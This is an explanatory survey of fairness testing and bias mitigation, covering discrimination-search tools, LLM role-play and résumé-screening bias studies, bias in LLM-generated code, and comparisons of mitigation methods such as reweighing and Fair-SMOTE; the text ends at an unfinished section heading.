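ADF, a tool for testing neural networks, needs access to the model's internals. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each field changes slightly, to alter an applicant's data in search of a case where two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get different answers. Other tools treat the model as a black box. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) describes several, including ExpGA, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate new test cases from promising initial ones.

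To choose seeds, Ma and colleagues trained a second model on the same data with the protected attributes altered. They used the records on which the two models disagreed, since the protected attribute probably matters there. Existing tools found 3,038 failures on average with these seeds, up from 1,803 with their original ones.

That comparison is typical of how researchers in this area define success. Mamman and colleagues reviewed 20 papers and found that the papers on individual discrimination mostly report the number of test cases, the share that fail and the time needed to generate them. Only two of the 20 papers tested group fairness.

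A count of failures is a reasonable way to compare search tools, but a poor measure of how much a program discriminates. Suppose a loan program's decisions depend on colour only within a narrow band of income and savings. A good local search will find that band and return thousands of nearly identical failures, even if hardly any real applicants fall there. An hour's search might find fewer failures in a program whose decisions depend on colour across the whole population. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related objection that these tools typically report discriminatory cases without showing whether gaps between groups are statistically significant.

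Du and Chen's CausalFT partly addresses the problem of proxies. It estimates from the training data which ordinary field depends most on the protected attribute, for example marital status when the protected attribute is age, and lets both differ within a pair. Adding this to existing tools improved their results in 93% of 1,296 combinations of dataset, model, tool and metric, and exposed up to 420 more failures. But it loosens the definition of a failure. If two people differ in age and marital status, marital status alone may have changed the answer, and the test can't show whether that was justified.

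### People who could not exist

Many of the people these tools invent are implausible. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan to a 10-year-old. Such a case shows that the program reacts to a protected attribute, but fixing it helps no one if no such person will ever apply.

Xiao and colleagues' tool, LIMI, first trains a generative model to produce records that resemble the real data. It then approximates the boundary between approval and refusal inside that model and creates applicants close to it, where changing sex or race is most likely to change the decision. The researchers scored how closely the failing cases matched the original data, both in the distribution of each field and in the relationships between fields. LIMI scored 80% to 83%, gradient-based tools 63% to 74%, and the other black-box tools 41% to 69%. LIMI also found many more failures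 per hour, averaging about 150,000 for each neural network.

LIMI can still pair a realistic applicant with an unrealistic copy because, like Themis, it creates the copy by changing only the protected attribute. In the census data, that can turn a husband into a woman whose relationship field still contains "husband". *FairLay-ML* (Yu, Carreon and colleagues, 2024) describes a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and whom the model predicted to earn more than $50,000. Changing his sex flipped the prediction, but also changing "husband" to "wife" flipped it back.

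To see how often this happens, Yu and colleagues checked 100 test cases of the kind Themis generates by hand. Of the pairs that showed no discrimination after such corrections, 20.4% had failed the original test, while 27.5% of the pairs that did show discrimination had passed it. The sample is small, covers one dataset and depends on the researchers' own judgement, but errors of this size matter to anyone who wants to act on individual failures. They matter less for estimating a rough overall rate, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out.

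People also disagree about what counts as a proper twin. In a class exercise by Yu and colleagues, 17 students changed a man to a woman and then adjusted up to seven fields to try to build one. Nine found a version that changed the model's decision. Fellow students accepted all of these as realistic, but in half of their 12 assessments they objected that the result was no longer close to the original person. Some thought a separated person could still be a "husband" or "wife", and others thought a change of country made someone too different.

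One remedy is to write rules by hand, such as a rule that no record may describe a husband as female. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) does this but acknowledges that some of its invented people may still be unrealistic. In *TabChange*, Dahal and Kacker (2026) try to learn from the data when other fields need to be adjusted. Their tool measures how much the protected attribute reveals about every other field, and changes only the attribute if the connections are weak. If they are strong, a neural network builds a version of the record without information about the attribute, then reconstructs the person with the new value.

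Dahal and Kacker judged the twins' realism by checking them against patterns extracted from each dataset. Changing only race in the census data violated none of these patterns, which suggests that Themis's simple method is sometimes adequate. For sex, which is strongly connected with the relationship field, their tool produced the closest realistic twin for 64% of people, compared with 33% for an earlier generative method. The tool did much worse on the German credit data, where it classified the connections with sex as weak and changed sex alone. Only 45% of the resulting twins fitted the patterns, so weak links between pairs of fields evidently don't guarantee a realistic twin. The evaluation measured only the quality of the twins, not how many fairness failures would disappear with better ones.

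### Repair by retraining

The easiest way to pass a causal test is to delete the colour field, which immediately reduces the score to zero. A bank that aims only to pass the test could stop there and end up with rule A.

Most researchers instead keep the field and retrain the model with failing cases added to the training data, so that it learns to treat twins alike. An invented applicant has no repayment record, so a person or a program must also supply a label. Retraining is a practical way to check whether the failures matter, because a useful set of them should make the model fairer.

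The evidence that retraining on failing cases reduces discrimination is mixed. Xiao and colleagues retrained neural networks with a number of failing cases equal to 30% of the original data. With LIMI's cases, the share of inputs that failed dropped on average by 46% for random inputs and 33% for real records, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. Gaps between groups shrank only slightly, by about 2 points for selection rates.

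In a model trained on bank marketing data, changing only a person's age changed the prediction for 28% of real records. Retraining with LIMI's test cases reduced this to 17%. Retraining with ExpGA's reduced it to 26% but widened the gap in selection rates between age groups from 23 to 28 points. Xiao and colleagues suspect that unrealistic test cases caused this. A team that measured only how often age changed the prediction would have missed the wider gap and considered the model improved.

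Akash and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 on neural networks for the census data. Retraining on Themis's cases increased the number of failures in at least five of the networks, in one from 7,173 to 7,571. Cases from ExpGA and LIMI usually helped, sometimes a great deal. But on one network, retraining with LIMI's cases removed 70% of the failures while the F1 score for identifying high earners dropped to zero, meaning that the model no longer correctly identified any of them.

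Their alternative, Remi, leaves the model unchanged and adds guardrails. It learns simple rules that describe where twins get different answers. For a program that predicts reoffending, it found that sex affected the result for defendants aged 20 or under with at most three previous offences. When a new case matches one of these rules, the program can pass it to a person instead of deciding itself. On the network where retraining with Themis's cases had backfired, guardrails reduced failures from 7,173 to 4,111 with little effect on accuracy.

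In the hiring program, guardrails reduced the 2,250 failures to two. They also flagged 2,670 applicants whose twins had received the same answer, so more than half of the human reviews would have been unnecessary. A case sent to a reviewer no longer counts as a failure, whatever the reviewer decides, and reviewers can discriminate too.

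## Testing language models for biased answers and biased code

Themis needs a fixed list of fields, such as those on a loan application. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, accept and return free text, so a tester has to invent the questions and decide what counts as a biased answer. *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automates both steps for models that play a social role, such as a lawyer or a police officer. Model providers recommend role prompts to get better answers, so this use is common.

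### Generating roles and questions

Li and colleagues' tool, BiasLens, starts from 11 attributes, including age, race, religion and occupation. For each attribute, it prompts GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to list 50 roles (social groups that might be especially likely to discriminate against others). GPT-4o then writes 60 questions for each of the 550 roles, split equally among yes/no, multiple-choice and "why" questions. The researchers dropped 136 faulty questions, leaving 32,864.

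GPT-4o has to phrase every yes/no question so that "no" is the unbiased answer, for example by asking whether one group is smarter than another. Every multiple-choice question ends with an unbiased option, such as declining to choose, and any other choice counts as biased. Neither type therefore needs a separate answer key. "Why" questions, such as why one group is smarter than another, have no fixed answer, so a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judges three times whether the response justifies the prejudice, and the majority decides.

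Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, BiasLens asks each question three times and records a bias only if at least two answers are biased. All three answers agreed for 97% of yes/no questions, 83% of multiple-choice questions and 79% of why questions. For about a tenth of the multiple-choice and why questions, exactly one of the three answers was biased. BiasLens doesn't record a bias in these cases, but someone who asks only once may still get the biased answer.

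The 2026 version of the study covers ten models released between April 2024 and August 2025. They gave biased answers in 107,580 of 328,640 combinations of model and question, or about a third. The rate was lowest for GLM-4.5, at 23%, and highest for Llama-3-8B, at 52%. GPT-5 Mini, the newest of the ten, had a rate of 34%. Question format made an even larger difference. The models gave biased answers to 6% of yes/no questions, 42% of multiple-choice questions and 50% of why questions, so the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of formats.

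In one example, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B declined to choose when asked whether Asian or European architects produce more functional designs. When they were told to answer as an architect, GPT-4o-mini picked the Asian architects and Llama picked the European ones. Removing the roles reduced the number of biased answers for all ten models, by 24% on average. But about 81,500 biased answers remained, so most of the measured bias did not depend on a role.

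GPT-4o had also chosen the roles for their expected prejudice. A model that plays a prejudiced character convincingly may be doing what the user wants. This behaviour would be a defect in a loan adviser but perhaps not in a tool for novelists. Roles also don't always add bias. In *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), models invented people, and telling the models to act as an expert in user research made no significant difference to bias.

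### How far to trust an automated judge

Li and colleagues had two fairness researchers check samples of the results, with a third to settle disagreements. The built-in answer was correct for 94.6% of the yes/no questions and 94.4% of the multiple-choice questions. For why questions, the GPT-4o-mini judges' verdicts matched the researchers' on only 80.7% of answers, compared with 60.4% for an older method that searched for phrases such as "because".

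The judges missed only 2.6% of the biased answers, so most of the disagreements must be false alarms, which make up at least 16 of every 100 answers to why questions. BiasLens recorded a bias for about half of the why questions, so perhaps a third of those findings are wrong. Li and colleagues write that they excluded GPT-4o-mini from the tested models to avoid self-evaluation, but their results include it.

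Some answers are hard for people to judge too. One answer described younger clients as more adaptable but ended by insisting on equal treatment. One annotator considered it neutral, the other saw an age stereotype, and the arbitrator agreed with the second.

A newer judge, GPT-5.1, did little better on a similar task. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it matched human labels in 82% of 216 cases when deciding whether a model's written reasoning was biased. Automated judges are more dependable on factual questions. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B identified which inputs influenced a program's decision with 98% accuracy on 126 programs that a researcher had labelled by hand.

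### Two prompts that differ only in a name

In metamorphic testing, the tester writes a rule for how a change in the input should affect the output, then looks for violations. This avoids having to judge any answer on its own. *GenFair* (2025) gives the example of a sorting program, which should produce the same sorted list if the tester reverses the input. The causal test in Themis applies the same idea to the fields of a form.

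Suppose an employer asks a model whether to invite an accountant with six years' experience to a phone interview, and wants a yes or no with a reason. Two prompts are identical except that one calls the applicant Greg Baker and the other Jamal Baker. The test passes only if both get the same yes or no, though the wording of the reasons may differ.

The rule also has to cover cases where different answers are right. If the prompts gave ages of 17 and 37 instead of two names, and the job was legally open only to adults, the answers should differ. The tester should write down such exceptions before seeing any results.

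Randomness also complicates this test, because the model might give different answers even if both prompts said Greg. The tester could run each prompt 100 times. If Greg got 62 invitations and Jamal 58, chance could easily explain the 4-point gap, since its standard error is about 7 points. A gap of 75 to 50 would be much harder to explain by chance.

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that each test case also specify the purpose of the prompt, the conversation around it and the acceptable difference. Its method detected up to 60% more violations than existing metamorphic tests, especially where unfairness depended on the purpose or context.

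### When the model writes the program

A developer may ask a language model to write a program that makes decisions, rather than make them itself. Any bias then becomes part of the code and applies to everyone the program assesses. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested five models from 2023 on 334 tasks about income, employment and health insurance. The prompts listed personal attributes that the models could use but did not have to.

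Their tool parses each generated function to find its inputs and the values it uses. It then runs the function on pairs of people who differ in one protected attribute, as Themis does. Human reviewers checked the few functions that would not run.

GPT-4 produced functions biased by age in 40% of tasks, by gender in 39% and by race in 3%. GPT-4-turbo produced functions biased by age in 52%. Repeating a task often changed the outcome. When GPT-4 attempted each task five times, it wrote at least one gender-biased function for 75% of the tasks, but all five were biased for only 10%.

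Running the code is a more reliable check than asking a model for an opinion. In a manual check of one model's functions, the tool raised no false alarms and found 141 of 153 biases. It missed some biases because none of its test ages was above 65. Adding more test values let it find the biases it had missed, but increased the testing time from about one minute to 66 minutes.

The definition of bias is more debatable, because Huang and colleagues treated education and occupation as protected attributes, and employers often have good reason to consider education. GPT-4's overall rate of 60% therefore includes some functions that few people would call discriminatory.

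The prompt can also make generated code biased. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) had GPT-4o write credit-risk functions. They counted a function as biased by an attribute if changing that attribute altered the result for more than about 10% of people. When the prompt required the functions to use every listed attribute, 62% were biased by sex, compared with 21% when GPT-4o could choose which attributes to use. Even with that choice, 78% of its functions for predicting income were biased by sex and 99% by age, but none by race.

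Most of these tests examine explicit rules, such as an if-statement that adds points for being male. Real decision programs often learn their rules from data, so Bui and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5 Mini from 2025, to write code that trains a predictive model. The models included sensitive attributes among the inputs in about 88% of cases, compared with 59% when they wrote if-statements. On an income task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B showed no significant use of race in if-statements but included it in 94% of the training programs. A low rate for race in the earlier tests is therefore weak evidence that a model will leave race out of training programs.

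The models were selective about which columns they kept. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, included 89% of the sensitive attributes but only 11% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. Bui and colleagues measured only the risk of bias, because a trained model might give little weight to a sensitive attribute it receives. Their test also doesn't cover proxies, so a program that left out race would pass even if it used postcodes that stand in for race.

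### What prompts and test feedback change

Huang and colleagues first tried to prevent bias with instructions, then gave the models the results of the failed tests and asked them to correct the code. The table shows the percentage of functions with any bias. Every instruction in the table named the attributes to avoid.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with test results | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4-turbo with test results |
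|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | – | 76 | – |
| Avoid bias | 36 | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Avoid bias, with two examples | 69 | 6 | 61 | 4 |
| Think step by step about which attributes may cause bias | 32 | 5 | 28 | 0.3 |

Test results help because models often fail to recognise bias in their own code. GPT-3.5-turbo identified only 19% of its own age-biased functions. Ling, Rabbi and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Unveiled*, similarly reduced bias by up to 90% with feedback from their test tool, Solar. These gains are somewhat inflated because the same tests supplied both the feedback and the final score. Repairs can also break the code. Huang and colleagues checked ten repaired functions by hand and found that three no longer did the same job.

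Telling a model to reason first has mixed effects. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* that asking GPT-3.5-turbo to think step by step and ensure fairness raised the share of biased functions from 61% to 73%. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on nine open models, where reasoning cut the average from 64% to 40%.

But much of that improvement may come from worse code, because a program with no working scoring rule would count as unbiased in this test. The four models with the largest reductions in bias were also the only four whose overall code quality fell. CodeLlama-7B's bias rate fell from 78% to 21%, while its quality score fell from 0.47 to 0.14. For the other five models, the average bias rate fell only from 61% to 56%.

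Precise instructions work better than general ones, at least for larger models. When Bui and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to avoid biased code, its use of sensitive attributes in training programs fell only from 89% to 86%. Telling it not to use sensitive attributes reduced this to 57%, and listing the attributes by name reduced it to 4%. Even with the full list, the smaller CodeGemma 7B still used them in 76% of cases.

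Rabbi and colleagues built this idea into a tool that sorts attributes into required and restricted ones before a model writes any code, then checks the code against that list. It reduced bias in GPT-3.5-turbo's code by 65%. By contrast, telling every agent in a team of AI agents to be fair produced worse results than giving no fairness instruction. These results modestly support written requirements, although someone still has to decide what belongs on the list.

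### Résumé screening with newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the broadest recent hiring test. It tested 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, on about 24,000 pairs of applications for real US entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white, and the model had to answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

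GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 3.0 points (Llama-3.1-8B), and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that significantly favoured men, and most of the others favoured women. Results from old models therefore can't be assumed to apply to new ones, though only one model in this trend dates from 2023.

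Gaps this small would usually satisfy the four-fifths rule. If a model invited 50% of one group and 53% of the other, the impact ratio would be 0.94. But a small average gap can hide many individual failures. Changing the name reversed Llama-3.1-8B's decision in 15% of pairs, and most of these reversals cancelled out because they went in both directions.

The pattern can also depend on what the models are asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with identical work history, education and skills. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1% to 3%. A good part of the gap came from descriptive words that differed between the versions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Still, the estimates from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, were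 $899 higher for men on average, whereas no model from 2024 or later significantly favoured men in Gao and colleagues' interview test.

According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran repeated name tests in hiring, lending and medical triage with an analysis plan fixed in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and switching between rating and ranking affected the results about as much as demographics did. Removing names doesn't rule out bias, because nine open models in *Beyond the Name* (2026) could still infer people's background from de-identified résumés.

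### From benchmark scores to decisions

A benchmark score is a poor guide to how a model will treat applicants. GPT-4o-mini gave biased answers to 38% of the role-playing questions, yet it favoured Black names by only 0.6 points in the interview test. Sorokovikova and colleagues found the reverse in a 2025 comparison cited by Keita and colleagues, with negligible bias in benchmark answers and the most pronounced bias in advice on salary negotiation.

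Even a test of decisions can mislead if the prompt is too simple. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that anti-bias instructions stopped working when the prompt included realistic hiring context. Gaps in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *AgentFairBench* (2026) concludes from this that a measured gap is only as informative as the context in the prompt.

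An employer should therefore test the exact model, instructions and documents it plans to use, and repeat the test after every update. Gao and colleagues have the most current of these results for hiring, but they switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models and allowed only one-word answers. Their panel also stops at April 2026 and consists mostly of cheaper or open models, so it provides little evidence about the strongest systems released since. None of these experiments recorded whom a company went on to hire. That would require outcome data from a deployed tool, an issue the pymetrics case raises.

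## Bias mitigation methods compared on the same tasks

Researchers have proposed many ways to repair a model that fails a fairness test. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on these methods and sorts them by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes how the model learns, and post-processing changes the model's outputs.

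Most papers test a new method against a few others on one or two metrics, so their results are hard to compare. To fix this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran 17 methods on the same tasks for *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. On average, the methods made the models significantly fairer in fewer than half the cases.

### Before training: weights and invented records

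Reweighing leaves every training record as it is but makes some count for more than others. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each record the weight

weight = (share of records in the group × share with the label) / share with both

The numerator is the share of people who would be in the group and have the label if the two were unrelated. In their example, an employer hired four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants. If sex and hiring were unrelated, hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They actually make up 40%, so each hired man gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

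| Record | Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, hired | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Man, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Woman, hired | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Woman, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

After weighting, the hiring rate is 3 out of 5 for both sexes. The trained model may still favour men, because the weights apply only in training and other inputs, such as the type of job, can stand in for sex. The method also treats the whole gap as an error in the records. That is reasonable for an employer whose records reflect past prejudice, but less so for the bank if purple applicants do repay less often. Toolkits such as the one from Holistic AI include reweighing, and Amsterdam later tried it on a welfare-fraud model.

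Fair-SMOTE, a proposal from software engineering, changes the records themselves. It builds on SMOTE, a standard technique that balances the labels by creating records with the rarer label, each a blend of two similar real records. Used alone, SMOTE can make a model less fair. In US census data, high earners are the rarer label and 86% of them are men, so SMOTE adds mostly men. In *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021) tested SMOTE and three similar techniques on these data, and the gap between men's and women's selection rates grew from 21 percentage points to between 33 and 37.

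Fair-SMOTE instead brings every combination of group and label up to the same size. For the ten job applicants, it would add three rejected men, two hired women and one rejected woman, so that each combination has four. It also deletes records that fail a version of the causal test, which removes between 3% and 19% of the rows, depending on the dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that it reduced bias as much as earlier methods, with better F1 scores and recall (the share of actual positives that a model finds).

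### During training: a penalty or an adversary

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. In-processing adds a charge for unfairness:

total cost = prediction error + λ × unfairness

Suppose training minimizes a model's error rate plus λ times its gap in approvals between groups. One loan model is wrong about 15% of applicants and has a 20-point gap, while another is wrong about 18% and has a 5-point gap. If λ is 0.1, their totals are 0.17 and 0.185, so training selects the more accurate model. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 0.25 and 0.205, so training selects the fairer one. Somebody at the bank has to choose λ, which determines how much accuracy training will give up to narrow the gap.

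*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) replaces the fixed penalty with a second model, the adversary. The main model predicts repayment, and the adversary is trained to predict the applicant's colour from the main model's prediction. Training adjusts the main model so that it predicts repayment well while the adversary predicts colour badly. If the repayment predictions carry no information about colour, the adversary can do no better than chance. The bank discards the adversary after training, and the main model can run without data on anyone's colour.

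### After training: a different cut-off for each group

Post-processing adjusts a model's decisions without changing the model. The standard reference, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), shows how to choose a separate cut-off score for each group. Its goal, equal opportunity, is that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. A stricter goal, equalised odds, also requires equal chances across groups for people who would default, and meeting it may take a partly random cut-off.

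Rule B from the twenty-applicant example is a group-specific cut-off, since it requires high savings from green applicants but only middling savings from purple ones. Reject option classification, one of the methods Chen and colleagues tested, works similarly. It approves people from the disadvantaged group and refuses people from the advantaged one when they fall near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. If the bank treats middling savers as the uncertain cases, this method turns rule A into rule B.

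That closes the gap in selection rates but widens the gap in equal opportunity from zero to 33 points, because rule B approves every purple applicant who would repay and only two thirds of the green applicants who would.

### What 17 methods did to eight tasks

Chen and colleagues tested 12 distinct methods, three of them in several versions, for a total of 17. They used five public datasets, covering income, reoffending, credit risk, bank marketing and medical care. Three of the datasets have two protected attributes and the others have one, which makes eight tasks. For each task they trained seven models, four of them neural networks. They repeated everything 50 times, each time training on a random 70% of the records and testing on the rest.

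They then compared the models with and without mitigation on 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness. The table gives the share of combinations of method, task and model in which the change was statistically significant.

| Change after mitigation | Share |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell | 66% |
| Performance fell, average of 11 measures | 53% |
| Gap in selection rates shrank | 59% |
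| Gap in equal opportunity shrank | 52% |
| Average gap in true and false positive rates shrank | 50% |
| Gap in error rates shrank | 24% |
| Fairness improved, average of four measures | 46% |

Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases. This figure counts single runs, without a significance test. Even with a method that did nothing, both would get worse in about a quarter of runs if chance moved fairness and performance up or down independently. The differences between methods are more informative, with both getting worse in 12% of runs with reweighing but 68% with one version of calibrated equalised odds, a post-processing method.

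No method was best in every scenario. A method that hides information about the protected attribute improved fairness most often, in 71% of scenarios, but greatly reduced performance in 89%. Fairway, which removes ambiguous records and then tunes the model for both fairness and performance, achieved the best trade-off most often, but in only 30% of scenarios. Fair-SMOTE did so in 6%.

### Why the comparison needs a baseline

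A smaller gap in approvals between groups proves little by itself, because a bank that refuses everybody has no gap. Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a benchmarking tool from 2021, to judge the trade-off between fairness and performance. Fairea replaces a random share of the original model's decisions with the most common label in the data, and records how fairness and performance change as that share rises from 10% to 100%. A useful mitigation method should lose less performance than this random replacement does for the same gain in fairness.

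Rule A is right about 17 of the twenty applicants, or 85%. Eleven of the twenty would not repay, so the most common label is "refuse". If the bank replaced a random half of its decisions with refusals, the expected gap in selection rates would halve to 10 points and expected accuracy would fall to 70%. To beat this baseline, a method that reduces the gap to 10 points has to keep accuracy above 70%. Without that comparison, the random refusals would look like a success because they narrow the gap, even though they give no purple applicant a loan.

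Reweighing did best, passing this test in 77% of runs, while the worst method passed in 13%. The methods did badly on the bank marketing data, where 87% of clients turned the offer down. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of lopsided data. The baseline probably contributes too, since a model that always predicts "no" is 87% accurate on this data, and random replacement lowers accuracy very little.

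Fairea doesn't work for every fairness measure. If the bank refuses everybody, it makes the wrong decision for 60% of green applicants and 30% of purple ones, so the gap in error rates widens from 10 points under rule A to 30. Chen and colleagues left that measure out of the trade-off analysis.

### Repairing one attribute can damage another

Reducing bias on one protected attribute may increase it on another, such as sex. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested 11 methods on five datasets and found that reducing bias on one attribute made the other less fair in 57.5% of scenarios. A method with no real effect on the other attribute would still make it slightly less fair about half the time, so a more informative figure is the 29% of scenarios in which the increase in bias was large and statistically significant. That share was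 63% for Fair-SMOTE and 3% for a method that equalises error rates after training.

Suppose, for example, that the bank uses reject option classification to reduce the gap between men and women. Purple men and green women often score near the cut-off, because each belongs to one favoured group and one disfavoured group. The method refuses these purple men and approves these green women, which widens the gap between purple and green people.

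Some methods can handle two protected attributes at once. Chen, Sarro and colleagues measured the largest gap between any two subgroups, such as green men and purple women. MAAT, which combines a model trained for performance with one trained for fairness, narrowed this gap in 98% of scenarios, reweighing in 90% and reject option classification in 7%. Handling two attributes instead of one raised the average loss in accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.4%. The loss in F1 roughly doubled, from 0.8% to 1.7%, which would not show up in a paper that reports only accuracy.

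### Who gains when the gap shrinks

A gap in lending can shrink because purple applicants get more loans or because green applicants get fewer. Critics call it levelling down when a method narrows the gap by making things worse for everybody, or for the better-off group without benefiting the other. Fairea's random refusals are a pure case. Earlier studies found levelling down in image and language tasks, so Chen, Li and colleagues looked for it in the kind of tabular data that banks use (*Software Fairness Dilemma*, 2025).

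Across eight methods and 32 tasks, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of cases and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. With reweighing, the disadvantaged group's average rate rose from 34.8% to 38.5%, while the advantaged group's fell from 48.9% to 44.6%. Chen, Li and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and worry that it will turn people against fairness measures.

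They suggest that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then do badly on new data, whereas the tabular models behaved much the same on both. They count approvals of people who do not qualify as benefits, although a loan that someone can't repay is a doubtful benefit. These approvals also became more common for the disadvantaged group in 61% of cases.

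To avoid the losses, they applied MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original model's predictions for everyone else. MirrorFair trains a second model on data with the protected attribute flipped and blends the two models' predictions. Compared with applying it to everyone, this raised the advantaged group's selection rate in 19 of 32 tasks and left the disadvantaged group's unchanged in 31. But it significantly widened the gap between the groups' selection rates in 16.

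Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the bank wants a smaller gap or more loans for purple applicants. Overall approvals also rose by 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.3, so a bank with a fixed sum to lend would have to refuse other applicants to fund the extra loans.

### Newer methods and language models

Progress since then looks gradual. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) proposes correlation tuning, which adjusts the training data to weaken the statistical link with the protected attribute. It beat the Fairea baseline in 79.9% of cases, compared with 76.7% for MirrorFair. Reweighing, a much older and simpler method, reached 77% in the earlier study, although the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable.

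*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each method on the census data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 13.3 points | 2.8 points |
| MirrorFair | 84.7% | 13.0 points | 4.3 points |
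| Adversary | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Equalised odds | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Reject option | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |

The two methods that most narrowed the gap in selection rates widened the gap in equal opportunity, as rule B did. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but reject option classification reduced it more. Results also varied by task. On the reoffending data, adversarial debiasing cut the gap in selection rates by race from 29 points to 14 but widened the gap by sex from 28 to 35.

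Li and colleagues mainly tested whether language models could outperform traditional bias mitigation methods. They gave GPT-4o-mini 16 example records in each prompt and tried eight ways of choosing or altering the examples to make its predictions fairer. The traditional methods did much better, with gaps in selection rates about half as large and accuracy 11% higher. On the census data, this conclusion also held for four stronger models, including GPT-5 from 2025.

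Earlier papers had reported better results for language models, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the test data. Those papers used test sets with equal numbers from each group and label, a balance that a bank, for example, can't choose to have among its applicants. When Li and colleagues switched from a balanced test set to one with the natural mix of people, the average gap in selection rates rose by 138%.

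*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that a well-tuned standard model could match or beat the specialised methods on image and vision-language tasks. Chen and colleagues left their three traditional models at the default settings, so tuning alone might have produced some of the gains they measured. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, cites a finding that adding more features improved fairness by up to 38%. The bank would do well to try tuning and adding features before it accepts lower accuracy in exchange for fairness.

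### Old datasets, skewed labels and lucky splits

Almost all of this evidence comes from the same few datasets. According to Chen and colleagues, 90% of fairness papers use three datasets or fewer. The census data date from 1994, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, a prediction that did not decide anyone's loan or job. The reoffending data come from a single county in Florida, and the German credit data cover only 1,000 people. Some of the tasks also have little bias to reduce. In the credit data that Li and colleagues used, the gap between the sexes was only 2 points before any mitigation.

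Biased labels distort the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A model that stopped copying the loan officers' prejudice would disagree with the records more often, so its measured accuracy would fall even if its decisions got better. This could explain part of the 66% in the table of results. If the labels are sound and the groups really differ, the loss of accuracy is real, but we can't tell from the dataset alone which situation applies.

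Results on small datasets also depend on how the data happen to be split. A test on 30% of the German data covers 300 people. If 100 of them are women and the model approves about three quarters of everyone, the measured gap in approval rates between men and women has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so one favourable split could make an ineffective method look good.

Chen and colleagues largely solved that problem by averaging over 50 splits, whereas Li and colleagues used only three. But all 50 splits reshuffle the same 1,000 people, so they can't show what would happen with new applicants. Because the splits overlap, the significance tests also make the results look more certain than they are.

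Chen and colleagues reply that they would have preferred to use deployed systems, but companies keep the code and data private. They also chose types of model that most banks use, according to a UK government report, and they argue that biased data do not invalidate a comparison of methods. This defence is fair, but the bank still can't simply adopt the method that did best. One pre-processing method gave the best trade-off in 77% of scenarios for sex in the reoffending data, but in none for either attribute in the census data. The bank would have to rerun the comparison on its own records for every protected attribute, using the metric from its written requirement.

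### Which methods the law might allow

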